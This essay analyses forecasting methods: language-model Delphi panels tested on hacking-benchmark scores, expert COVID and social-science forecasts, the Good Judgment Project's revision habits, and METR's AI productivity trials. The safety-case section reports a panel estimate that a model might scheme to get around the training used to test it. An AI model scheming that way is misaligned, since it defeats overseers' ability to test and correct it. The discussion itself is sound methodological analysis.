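A three-round Delphi study with people typically takes three to four months, according to *Scalable Delphi* (Lorenz and Fritz, 2026). When Lorenz and Fritz repeated three studies of human experts with language models in place of the experts, each run took 5 to 24 minutes and cost $2 to $76.

Their procedure gives one language model five expert roles, or personas. For questions about hacking, these include a specialist in defending networks, a malware analyst and a compliance officer. Each persona receives the same briefing and gives an estimate with written reasons. Another language model, acting as mediator, summarises the estimates and the arguments for higher and lower values. The personas then revise their estimates, and the researchers take the mean or median, depending on the question.

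Panels of language models are fast, but the models' knowledge is not current. The training data of the two main models, OpenAI's GPT-5.1 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1, ended in September 2024 and January 2025, respectively. The briefing has to include anything newer, so somebody still has to decide which news matters.

### Tests against known scores

Many quantities in a risk assessment, such as the chance that a certain kind of attack succeeds, can't be observed directly. Lorenz and Fritz therefore tested their panels on similar quantities with known values, the scores of various AI agents on three collections of hacking tasks. They hid one score, showed the panel the rest with descriptions of the agents, and asked it to estimate the hidden one.

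| Test | GPT-5.1's average error | Opus 4.1's average error | Error from guessing the average of the others |
|---|---|---|---|
| BountyBench (finding, exploiting and fixing flaws) | 5.7 points | 6.1 points | 12.3 points |
| Cybench (hacking competition tasks) | 4.5 points | 4.9 points | 20.0 points |
| CyberGym (writing code that exploits known flaws) | 5.6 points | 4.9 points | 16.7 points |

These are good results, and two of the three open models that Lorenz and Fritz tried did about as well. But the panels answered in a single round, without a mediator or revision, so the test supports averaging several answers from a language model but doesn't show whether a Delphi discussion improves them.

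The headline correlations of 0.91 to 0.98 between estimates and true scores also need some care. On BountyBench, agents found at most 12.5% of flaws but fixed between 25% and 90%, so predicting the average for each type of task gives a correlation of 0.79. Within a single type of task, the panels' correlation was 0.71, compared with 0.97 and 0.95 overall.

Lorenz and Fritz then varied the evidence. When they hid the names of both the agents and the tests, the correlation was 0.30 on BountyBench, −0.22 on Cybench and −0.40 on CyberGym. With full information, it rose to 0.71, 0.97 and 0.92, respectively.

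The negative starting correlations make the improvement look larger than it was. Suppose three agents score 10, 20 and 60, and a forecaster who knows nothing else guesses each hidden score by averaging the other two. The guesses are 40, 35 and 15, so the best agent gets the lowest guess. Hiding a higher score always leaves a lower average, so a sensible but uninformed guess produces a negative correlation. Still, the improvement on Cybench and CyberGym is far too large for this effect to explain.

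Most of the gain came from revealing the agents' names, so the models may have memorised the scores. To check, the researchers asked the models for the Cybench scores without showing them any other scores. The average error was 18.9 points for GPT-5.1 and 13.4 for Opus 4.1, about three to four times as large as in the main test. BountyBench and CyberGym also came out after both models' training data ended. Memorised scores therefore can't explain most of the accuracy, though general knowledge of which AI models are strong probably helped a lot.

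On CyberGym, the panels made their largest error when the hidden agent had beaten every agent they could see. This is the most relevant result for forecasting AI progress, because predicting next year's record always involves extrapolating beyond the best score so far. LEAP's experts also had trouble with this.

### Tests against human panels

In one of the repeated studies, Malcolm Murray and colleagues asked two groups of security experts how likely attackers were to succeed in developing malware with help from AI of various abilities. GPT-5.1's estimates differed from the first group's by 5.0 points on average. But the two human groups differed by 16.6 points, so GPT-5.1 was at least 11.6 points from the second. Because the experts disagreed this much and nobody knows which group was closer to the truth, GPT-5.1's agreement with the first group doesn't show that its estimates were accurate.

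Another study asked nine experts about ransomware, software that locks a victim's files until the victim pays. The panels agreed fairly well with the people on probabilities but much less well on numbers that have no upper limit. For the most capable AI, the median estimates were:

| Panel | Criminal groups | Attempts per group | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human experts | 30 | 400 | 12,000 |
| GPT-5.1 | 27 | 310 | 8,370 |
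| Opus 4.1 | 175 | 900 | 157,500 |

A risk model multiplies such estimates together. Using Opus 4.1's estimates instead of the human experts' would multiply the predicted number of attacks by 13, before counting any differences in the later steps.

In the same study, revision clearly made one answer worse. The briefing listed a 30% chance that a victim pays and an average payment of $550,000. The question was meant to ask how much victims pay when they pay, but its wording was ambiguous. Four of the five personas on each model started from 0.3 × $550,000, or $165,000, which averages in the victims who pay nothing.

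On Opus 4.1, the only persona that had read the question as intended estimated $575,000. After the mediator reported a mean of $254,000, it lowered its estimate to $275,000 and gave the reason "I was an outlier on the high side for ransom. Should moderate downward." Under the same procedure, the corresponding persona on GPT-5.1 kept its estimate and correctly suggested that the others had mixed the chance of payment into theirs.

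Lorenz and Fritz found the mistake by reading the models' reasoning. They reworded the question, ran it again, and got starting estimates within 6% of $550,000. Organisers of a human panel can also correct a bad question, but they rarely have the money to bring everyone back. LEAP's organisers, for example, couldn't cheaply have rerun their work-hours question with the right baseline.

In the third study, from 2019, experts estimated how much melting ice sheets would raise sea levels. Under strong warming, the model panels' medians for 2050 were about 65 mm, roughly half the human median of 120 mm. For 2300, the two models' medians differed by a factor of 2.6.

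Lorenz and Fritz also reran this study with measurements made after the experts had answered. GPT-5.1's medians fell by 11–28%, and its estimate for 2300 under strong warming fell from 1,178 mm to 941 mm. The measurements covered only a few years, and none differed clearly from the earlier trend. A coherent forecaster who had expected the melting to speed up could lower an estimate on such evidence, but it is unknown whether 237 mm was the right amount, and Lorenz and Fritz make no claim about that. The rerun shows that a panel of language models can respond to new evidence within half an hour, which no human panel in the earlier cases did.

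### Five personas on one model

People on a panel can inform one another because they know different things. Personas that share a model and a briefing have no private knowledge to exchange. They can produce different arguments, but they all share the model's factual errors.

In the ransomware study, different personas on the same model initially differed by an average of 2.4 points on each task, while the same persona on different models differed by 4.8. After the mediator's summary, the gap between personas had shrunk to 0.5 points, but the gap between models was still 4.4. In another test, replacing the five specialists with five identical "superforecasters" changed the average estimates by only two or three points.

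Adding personas therefore helps much less than adding independent experts. If each estimate has an error with variance σ², and any two errors have correlation ρ, the variance of the average of k estimates is

σ² × (ρ + (1 − ρ)/k)

Averaging five estimates reduces the typical error by 55% if their errors are independent (ρ = 0), but by only 8% if the errors have a correlation of 0.8, an invented but plausible value. At that correlation, averaging estimates from 50 personas reduces the typical error by only 10%.

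In the ransomware study, the human panel converged less than Opus 4.1's. The researchers' measure of spread fell from 0.73 to 0.55 between rounds for the human panel and from 0.49 to 0.19 for Opus 4.1's. GPT-5.1's personas hardly differed to begin with. A narrow final range from a language model panel is therefore not evidence of certainty, and Lorenz and Fritz recommend judging uncertainty from the first round and from the disagreement between models.

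### A Delphi procedure for safety cases

In an earlier paper, *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025) proposed using language models to decide how far to trust a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that an AI system is safe enough to use. They gave 40 professional roles to 50 copies of GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model. The copies answered for up to five rounds, stopping early if the standard deviation of their estimates fell below 10 points.

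The final estimate gives more weight to copies whose answers changed little between rounds. Barrett and colleagues regard such copies as more reliable, but a copy that repeats a wrong answer gets more weight than one that corrects it. In the reef study, most of the people who revised their answers became more accurate.

Barrett and colleagues also expected the variety of roles to make the forecasts more accurate. They didn't test this separately, and Lorenz and Fritz's results suggest that the choice of model matters more.

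They used the procedure to estimate how likely it was that various doubts about an example safety case were justified. The case argued that an AI system couldn't give cybercriminals dangerous help. The panel gave a 67% chance that developers have reasons not to shut down a risky system, and a 19% chance that a model would scheme to get around the training used to test it. Across ten runs, the standard deviations were between 4 and 7 points. This low variation shows that the procedure is repeatable, but a model with a consistent bias would also produce repeatable estimates.

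Even this variation is too large for a safety case. Barrett and colleagues calculated that an argument with seven independent parts needs about 99.3% confidence in each to reach 95% overall, since 0.993⁷ is about 0.95. If confidence in each part were 95%, overall confidence would be only 0.95⁷, or about 70%. A method whose answers vary by four points or more from run to run can't reliably distinguish 99.3% from 95%. Barrett and colleagues doubt that anyone can be that confident in judgements about the future, and they suggest combining language models with human experts.

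Regulators are increasing demand for such numbers. The European Union's code of practice for AI developers calls for "state of the art" risk modelling without defining it, according to *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, the September 2026 workshop report. Nuclear engineers can list most of the ways a reactor might fail and estimate the chance of each. The report argues that nobody can yet do this for general-purpose AI. A cheap panel could fill in hundreds of probabilities in an afternoon, but they wouldn't cover dangers that the risk model leaves out.

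### AI forecasters against skilled people

Language models have done well in tests on past questions. Barrett and colleagues tried their procedure on 100 yes/no Metaculus questions whose answers were already known, and found it better calibrated than the site's users, even though the users had more recent information. Their forecasts dated from just before each question closed, sometimes more than six months after the model's training data ended.

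But the language models mostly gave less extreme probabilities, which can be well calibrated without being informative. Barrett and colleagues would need to compare Brier scores to test both calibration and informativeness. They also found that the models disagreed more on questions they got wrong, but this result was not quite statistically significant (p = 0.053).

Lorenz and Fritz are more cautious about earlier research, which they say shows that language models approach the accuracy of human crowds. Neither comparison is with superforecasters, who are harder to beat.

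A live test, in which people and models forecast events that haven't happened yet, is more convincing than a test on past questions because no training data can contain the answers. Researchers also can't adjust their method after seeing which version would have scored best. ForecastBench, the subject of the dispute between the Forecasting Research Institute and Good Judgment, is a live test. But neither the institute's disputed prediction nor the tests on past questions establish that AI had overtaken superforecasters by late 2026.

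There is even less evidence about forecasts of AI progress. Barrett and colleagues give one calibration result for all 100 questions, whatever their subject. The scores that Lorenz and Fritz hid were about AI, but their panels could often see the scores of newer and better agents, which a real forecaster never can. A fairer test would give a language-model panel the same questions and baselines as LEAP's experts on the day a survey opens, rerun it whenever a new record appears, and score both panels at the end of the year.

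## Studies that measured how people revise their estimates

Few AI surveys publish both people's original and revised forecasts, and many of their questions have not resolved yet. In other fields, researchers have collected repeated forecasts of social trends, Covid-19 and world politics and compared them with what happened. METR has also tested programmers' estimates of how much AI speeds up their own work.

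### Social scientists and six months of new data

In *Insights into the accuracy of social scientists' forecasts of societal change*, the Forecasting Collaborative (2023) asked teams of social scientists to predict how American society would change in the first year of the pandemic. Teams could choose from 12 quantities, including life satisfaction, political polarisation, support for each main party, and several kinds of racial and gender bias.

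In the first tournament, which opened in spring 2020, 86 teams made 359 sets of monthly forecasts for May 2020 to April 2021. The teams received monthly figures from January 2017 to March 2020, and a spreadsheet plotted their forecasts beside these figures. Six months later, the organisers showed the teams how accurate their forecasts had been, gave them data up to September 2020 and invited them to revise. Another 34 teams joined at that point.

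The error measure was the mean absolute scaled error, which divides a forecaster's average error by the average monthly change in the historical data so that researchers can compare quantities on different scales. For example, if support for a party had moved by an average of 2 points a month and a team's forecasts missed by an average of 5 points, the team would score 2.5. A score of 1 means the forecasts missed by as much, on average, as always predicting no change from the month before would have missed in the historical data.

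The organisers also compared the teams with three simple rules: the average of past values, a random walk, which starts from the latest value and adds changes like those in the past, and a straight line extended from part of the history. In the first tournament, the scientists clearly beat all three rules on only one of the 12 quantities. In the second they did so on five, but on polarisation the straight line had only about half their error. Overall, 802 members of the public, who saw the same data as the teams in the first tournament, did about as well as the scientists.

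In the first tournament, most forecasts started close to the last few figures the teams had seen. The average error was 3.16 for the first six months and 2.59 for the last six, although distant months are usually harder to forecast. Many of the series had moved sharply when the pandemic began and then drifted back, so forecasts close to those last figures were least accurate in the summer. The Forecasting Collaborative interprets this as anchoring, but staying near the latest value is also sensible for someone who expects a shock and can't predict its direction.

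The new data helped teams that took part in both tournaments reduce their average error for the same six months, November 2020 to April 2021, by 22%, from 2.54 to 1.99.

However, the teams that revised their forecasts after seeing how their earlier ones turned out did no better than the newcomers. Both groups' forecasts were more accurate than the original ones, by almost the same amount. The Forecasting Collaborative concludes that updating did not lead to more accurate forecasts, but this is true only in the sense that newcomers with the same data did just as well.

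The returning teams' first forecasts didn't visibly make their later ones worse either. If those teams had clung to their first forecasts, they should have done worse than newcomers, who had none. But feedback could have helped the returning teams as much as anchoring hurt them. The teams also chose which forecasts to revise (180 of 356), and they may have picked the ones that had gone most obviously wrong. An organiser who worries that panel members stick to old answers could copy this design and put the same question to some new people.

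Teams that used past data did better than those that relied on theory or intuition alone, and simple statistical models did better than complicated ones. The teams' confidence was unrelated to their accuracy. Simple rules also did well in the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, but an average of past values would be a very poor forecast of AI test scores, which have mostly gone up rather than returning to earlier levels as social attitudes often do.

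### Weekly surveys at the start of the pandemic

McAndrew and Reich (2022), in *An expert judgment model to predict early stages of the COVID-19 pandemic*, ran 13 weekly surveys from February to May 2020. Each opened on a Monday and closed the next day, which left less time for news to make answers out of date than a month-long survey would. A typical survey had six questions. In all, 41 experts in modelling infectious disease took part, with 15 to 22 answering in any one week.

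Every week, the experts predicted how many Covid-19 cases the United States would have reported by Sunday. McAndrew and Reich pooled their probability distributions by averaging them with equal weights. The pooled median was on average 51% too low in the first four surveys and 2.5% from the reported number in the other nine.

The experts had begun to receive weekly feedback on 9 March, around the time their accuracy improved. But forecasting also became easier, because the epidemic's growth slowed. Suppose cases double every three days and an expert thinks they double every five. Over the six days from Monday to Sunday, cases quadruple, but the expert expects 2.3-fold growth, so the forecast is 43% too low. If cases later double every 30 days and the expert thinks they double every 50, the proportional mistake is the same but the forecast is only 5% too low. The forecasts could therefore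 have become much more accurate by May even if the experts had not become better at judging growth.

The 2.5% is also an average, so forecasts that were too high offset others that were too low. At least one of the nine seems to have been far off. According to *How well did experts and laypeople forecast the size of the COVID-19 pandemic* (Recchia, Freeman and Spiegelhalter, 2021), the fifth survey's 80% range for 22 March, as published at the time, was 7,061 to 24,180 cases. The actual number was 33,404, so the top of the range was 28% too low.

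That miss can be consistent with McAndrew and Reich's report that all 13 of their weekly 90% ranges contained the outcome, because a 90% range is wider than an 80% range and the researchers may have built the pooled distribution differently for the later paper. The good record evidently depends on how wide the ranges were. McAndrew and Reich suspect that theirs were too wide, though a perfectly calibrated panel would also have had a 25% chance (0.9¹³) of getting all 13 right.

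The experts were too optimistic about deaths as well. In five surveys between March and May, their pooled forecasts for the end of 2020 ran from 150,000 to just over 250,000, and the actual number was 336,802. The uncertainty ranges included that number every time, and they narrowed as evidence came in. The lower end rose from 6,000 deaths in mid-March to 118,000 in May, though the May range was an 80% range. The March forecast was more useful than its low median suggests, because the panel gave about a 45% chance of more than 250,000 deaths when fewer than 100 Americans had died.

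### How often individual experts' ranges held

In April 2020, Recchia and colleagues ran a single survey of 140 British experts and 2,086 members of the public, nearly all of whom answered within six days. The experts were mostly statisticians, mathematical modellers and clinicians. They gave a best estimate for each of four quantities and a range they thought had a 75% chance of containing the truth.

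| Quantity by the end of 2020 | Experts' median | Outcome | Experts whose range held it | Public whose range held it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Covid-19 deaths in the UK | 30,000 | 75,346 | 36% | 10% |
| Infections in the UK | 4.0 million | 6.4 million | 40% | 8% |
| Deaths per 1,000 infections, worldwide | 10 | 4.6 | 42% | 10% |
| Deaths per 1,000 infections, UK | 9.5 | 11.8 | 57% | 20% |

If the experts had been well calibrated, about 75% of their ranges would have contained the outcome. The last three outcomes are estimates, and all four outcomes are closely related, so one misjudgement about the epidemic could have made several answers wrong. Participants also gave their best estimate before their range, an order that tends to produce narrow ranges. These problems could make the experts look worse calibrated than they were, but the shortfall from 75% is large and appears on every question.

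Recchia and colleagues also cite a German survey from mid-March 2020 that shows how quickly a forecast can become outdated. Members of the public predicted how many people in Germany would die of Covid-19 by the end of the year. The death toll passed their median forecast 16 days later.

Pooling helps explain why McAndrew and Reich's ranges did better than those of Recchia's experts. In the fifth weekly survey, 18 modellers gave the smallest, most likely and largest number of cases they expected by 29 March. For 15 of them, the actual number was higher than their largest figure. With equal weights, the other three could still contribute up to 3/18, or 17%, of the pool's probability to numbers above the outcome. The pooled forecast therefore left some probability on a number that most of the modellers had ruled out, although its published 80% range was still too low.

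Across 44 questions, the pooled forecast ranked in the better half of all forecasts 36 times, but it was rarely the best. Giving more weight to experts who had done well before did not clearly improve it, because different experts did well in different weeks. This is a reason for caution in applying Cooke's classical model to a new and fast-moving subject, where a few early successes may be a poor guide to who will be right next month.

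*Forecasting the spatial spread of an Ebola epidemic in real time* (2025) describes two studies, one in Germany and Poland and one in the UK, that compared groups of people with mathematical models at forecasting Covid-19 a few weeks ahead. People tended to do better than the models on cases, while a combination of the models did better on deaths. Deaths follow earlier infections with a fairly regular delay, which may make them easier to model, whereas cases can change quickly when governments or the public react.

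### Testing the effect of a deadline

The modellers had two days to answer and the social scientists had up to several weeks, yet both groups underestimated how much would change in the spring of 2020. The comparison is poor evidence that deadlines don't matter, because the groups had different training and forecast different things. Neither these studies nor the AI surveys in the earlier sections assigned deadlines at random.

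An experiment would also need a deadline similar to LEAP's. In a laboratory, a researcher might give people ten seconds or two minutes for each answer, which limits how long they can think. LEAP's three-week deadline hardly limits thinking time, because the survey takes 44 minutes. It affects whether a busy expert finds a free hour, looks up the latest results, and comes back when something changes. Even a sound laboratory result about such short time limits could therefore be of little use for understanding LEAP.

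The experiment would also need to be fairly large. Suppose a short deadline reduces the share of 80% ranges that contain the outcome from 80% to 70%. Researchers would need about 290 independent answers in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting this. Answers to the same question aren't independent, since a single surprise can fall outside nearly everybody's range. Adding people to a five-question survey would therefore not be enough, and the organisers would have to repeat the experiment over many surveys.

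### Small, frequent updates

The largest body of evidence about revision comes from the Good Judgment Project, a research team that won a forecasting tournament on world politics. A US intelligence research agency sponsored the tournament, which ran from 2011 to 2015. The most accurate 2% of the project's forecasters each year became the first superforecasters.

Atanasov, Witkowski and colleagues (2020), in *Small steps to accuracy*, studied 515 of the project's forecasters, who had worked alone and could revise their estimates whenever they liked. The 481 questions stayed open for a median of 81 days. To avoid mistaking luck for a pattern, the researchers randomly split the questions into two halves, measured people's habits on one half and their accuracy on the other, and repeated this 50 times.

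The table shows the Brier scores their statistical model predicts for different habits. These scores run from 0 (best) to 2, so they are twice as large as on the scale used earlier for yes/no questions.

| Habit | Low value | Brier score | High value | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Different forecasts per question | 1.1 | 0.39 | 2.8 | 0.33 |
| Average size of a change | 10 points | 0.33 | 31 points | 0.39 |
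| Share of forecasts re-entered unchanged | 1% | 0.35 | 37% | 0.37 |

People who made frequent, small changes to their estimates were the most accurate. However, the advantage of revising often and the advantage of revising in small steps arose at different times, so this result does not by itself show that anyone could improve by adopting both habits.

People who made small changes did better mainly because their first forecasts were more accurate than other people's, which left them less to correct. To test whether small changes themselves improved accuracy, Atanasov and colleagues recalculated the forecasts with changes up to 30% smaller or larger than the real ones. They found that the forecasters had, on average, reacted to news by about the right amount, since making their changes 20–30% larger improved the average score by only 0.3%.

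Frequent updaters' first forecasts were no better than anyone else's, but their last ones were much better, which makes it more plausible that revising helped them. But they also read more and scored higher on tests of knowledge and open-mindedness. Someone who follows the news about a question closely will know more about it and have more reasons to revise, and requiring a less interested person to update every week wouldn't give them that knowledge.

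The date of a forecaster's last answer also affects accuracy, apart from how often they revise. On a question with a deadline, a good forecaster's estimate falls as time passes without the event. If the event never happens, someone who revises after two months will finish with a more accurate answer than an equally knowledgeable person who answered only at the start. A newcomer who first answers after two months would have the same advantage.

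Schuler, Murmann and colleagues (2025), in *Individual foresight*, point out that an ordinary Brier score rewards people for waiting. It averages a person's errors from their first forecast onwards, so someone who waits until the answer is nearly obvious can score very well. The Good Judgment Project reduced this advantage by filling in the group's average score for the days before a person's first forecast. But the group's forecasts also improve with time, so waiting could still help a person's score.

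The strongest evidence about cause comes from a part of the project in which the researchers randomly assigned about half of the participants to an hour of training on using base rates, combining evidence and revising forecasts. They later wrote in Scientific American that trained forecasters made smaller, more frequent changes and were more accurate. This shows that training can alter how people revise. But the course taught several skills at once, so the better scores could have come from using base rates, which would improve first forecasts and leave less to change.

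The benefit of training may also depend on how researchers measure accuracy. Schuler and colleagues rescored the tournament with a rule that counts errors more heavily as a question nears its end, on the grounds that late forecasts are easier. They conclude that, by this measure, training and teamwork may not have improved people's forecasting.

An organiser could directly test the effect of updating by sending weekly reminders to a random half of a panel. Both halves would be equally interested, so any difference in accuracy would come from the reminders.

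### Giving recent forecasts more weight

Reminders won't reach everyone, so an organiser will usually have to combine old answers with new ones. A simple model shows how much weight to give the new ones.

Suppose ten people answer before an important result and two answer after it. Each person's estimate is typically off by 10 points for reasons of their own, and these errors are independent. The result shifts the right answer by a typical 8 points in one direction or the other, and the ten early respondents all miss that shift. The expected squared error is 10²/10 + 8² = 74 for the early group's average and 10²/2 = 50 for the late group's. If the pool gives a weight of w to the late group, its expected squared error is

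50w² + 74(1 − w)²

The table compares three ways of pooling for this result and for a less important one that typically shifts the right answer by 3 points.

| Method | Expected squared error, 8-point shift | Expected squared error, 3-point shift |
|---|---|---|
| Count all 12 people equally | 53 | 15 |
| Drop the ten early answers | 50 | 50 |
| Use the best weights | 30 | 14 |

With the 8-point shift, the best weights give the two late respondents 60% of the total weight, although they are a sixth of the panel. With the 3-point shift, they get 28%, and equal weights are nearly as good. Dropping old answers is a bad general rule because it discards the judgement of eight or ten people to remove an error that may be small.

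The organiser has to judge how much a result should have changed the forecasts, which is hard from one survey. METR's new record during LEAP's eighth survey probably counts as a large shift, but it came so close to the deadline that there may have been very few later answers to weight.

### Programmers who misjudged the effect of AI

METR's trial with programmers is a rare case in which researchers can compare people's beliefs about AI, before and after direct experience, with a measured result. In *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) recruited 16 programmers who had worked on their open-source projects for an average of five years. The programmers chose 246 real tasks, which took about two hours each, and forecast how long each would take with and without AI. The researchers then randomly decided, for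 each task, whether the programmer could use AI.

Experts in economics and machine learning also forecast the result. They received details of the trial, the projects and the programmers' experience with AI, and had an incentive to be accurate.

| Source | Effect of AI on working time | A one-hour task would take |
|---|---|---|
| Economics experts' forecast | 39% less | 37 minutes |
| Machine-learning experts' forecast | 38% less | 37 minutes |
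| Programmers' forecast | 24% less | 46 minutes |
| Programmers' estimate afterwards | 20% less | 48 minutes |
| Measured result | 19% more | 71 minutes |

The 95% confidence interval for the measured slowdown ran from 2% to 39%, so AI may have made little difference to these programmers' speed. Even if the slowdown was only 2%, all four estimates were far too optimistic.

The outside experts may have started from the wrong baseline. Two earlier experiments had found that AI made people 21% and 56% faster at artificial coding tasks, and the experts' forecasts were about halfway between. That could be a coincidence, but those results were an obvious starting point. They were a poor guide to how AI would affect people working on large projects they already knew well.

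The programmers' small revision is harder to judge. They moved their estimate only 4 points towards a result that was 43 points away, even though they had recorded the working times themselves. But each did only about 15 tasks, and never the same task both with and without AI, so a programmer who spent 90 minutes on a task with AI could only guess how long it would have taken without it.

We can roughly calculate how far the programmers should have revised their estimates. Suppose a programmer's first forecast of the average effect has a typical error of 20 points, and the comparison between their own tasks with and without AI has a typical error of 30 points because some tasks are harder than others. The new evidence should then get a weight of 20²/(20² + 30²), or 31%, and the average programmer should have moved about 13 points, from 24% less time to 11% less. So they probably learned too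 little from their experience, but even a good forecaster in their position would have believed that AI saved time. The 4-point change they reported is also approximate, since the first figure comes from forecasts for individual tasks and the second from a general question at the end.

In METR's trial, programmers' self-reports were wrong even about whether AI helped. Such errors matter for AI forecasts that rely on self-reports. The AI Futures Project, for example, weighed Anthropic employees' estimates of how much AI speeds up their work when forecasting the arrival of the Automated Coder.

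### The follow-up in 2026

METR began a second trial in August 2025, with ten of the original programmers and 47 new ones, who worked on more than 800 tasks. In February, METR (2026) reported that AI had reduced working time by 18% for the returning programmers, with a confidence interval from 38% less time to 9% more, and by 4% for the new ones, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more. The AI Futures Project considered these results, expressed as uplifts of about 1.2 and 1.04, alongside the employees' reports.

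METR considers the new results unreliable and thinks they probably understate how much AI helped. Many programmers refused to take part because they didn't want to do half of their work without AI. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably put off others. Among those who took part, 30–50% said they had held back some tasks for which they wanted AI. One admitted avoiding tasks that AI could finish in two hours but that would otherwise take twenty.

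If programmers keep even a minority of tasks out of a trial, the results can hide much of AI's benefit. For example, if AI saves 10% of the time on 70 of 100 equally long tasks and 60% on the other 30, the average saving is 25%. If programmers keep 20 of those 30 tasks out of the trial, the average saving on the remaining 80 is about 16%.

TFD (2026), in *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment*, found some support for this explanation in METR's data. AI saved an estimated 12% of the time on tasks that programmers had expected it to speed up substantially, compared with 6% across all tasks. The programmers apparently had some idea of where AI would help, even if they misjudged how much. If so, AI would probably have helped more than average on the tasks they kept out of the trial.

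Measuring time had also become harder because some programmers worked on something else while an AI agent was busy, so it was unclear how many hours to count for each task. One programmer completed none of the tasks that had to be done without AI.

The experts' 2025 forecasts concerned the first trial and its older tools, so the follow-up doesn't make them right, but it makes the 19% slowdown out of date as a baseline for new forecasts. METR thinks AI was probably speeding programmers up more by early 2026 than a year before, though it says its data are only very weak evidence of how much. Anyone asking experts today to forecast AI's effect on programming would have no reliable current figure to show them.

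METR is considering shorter trials with higher pay, and trials in which everyone does a fixed set of tasks. It could also assign each programmer to use AI for all of their tasks or none of them. That would stop people from holding back particular tasks, but it would make the trial even less attractive to anyone who doesn't want to work without AI.
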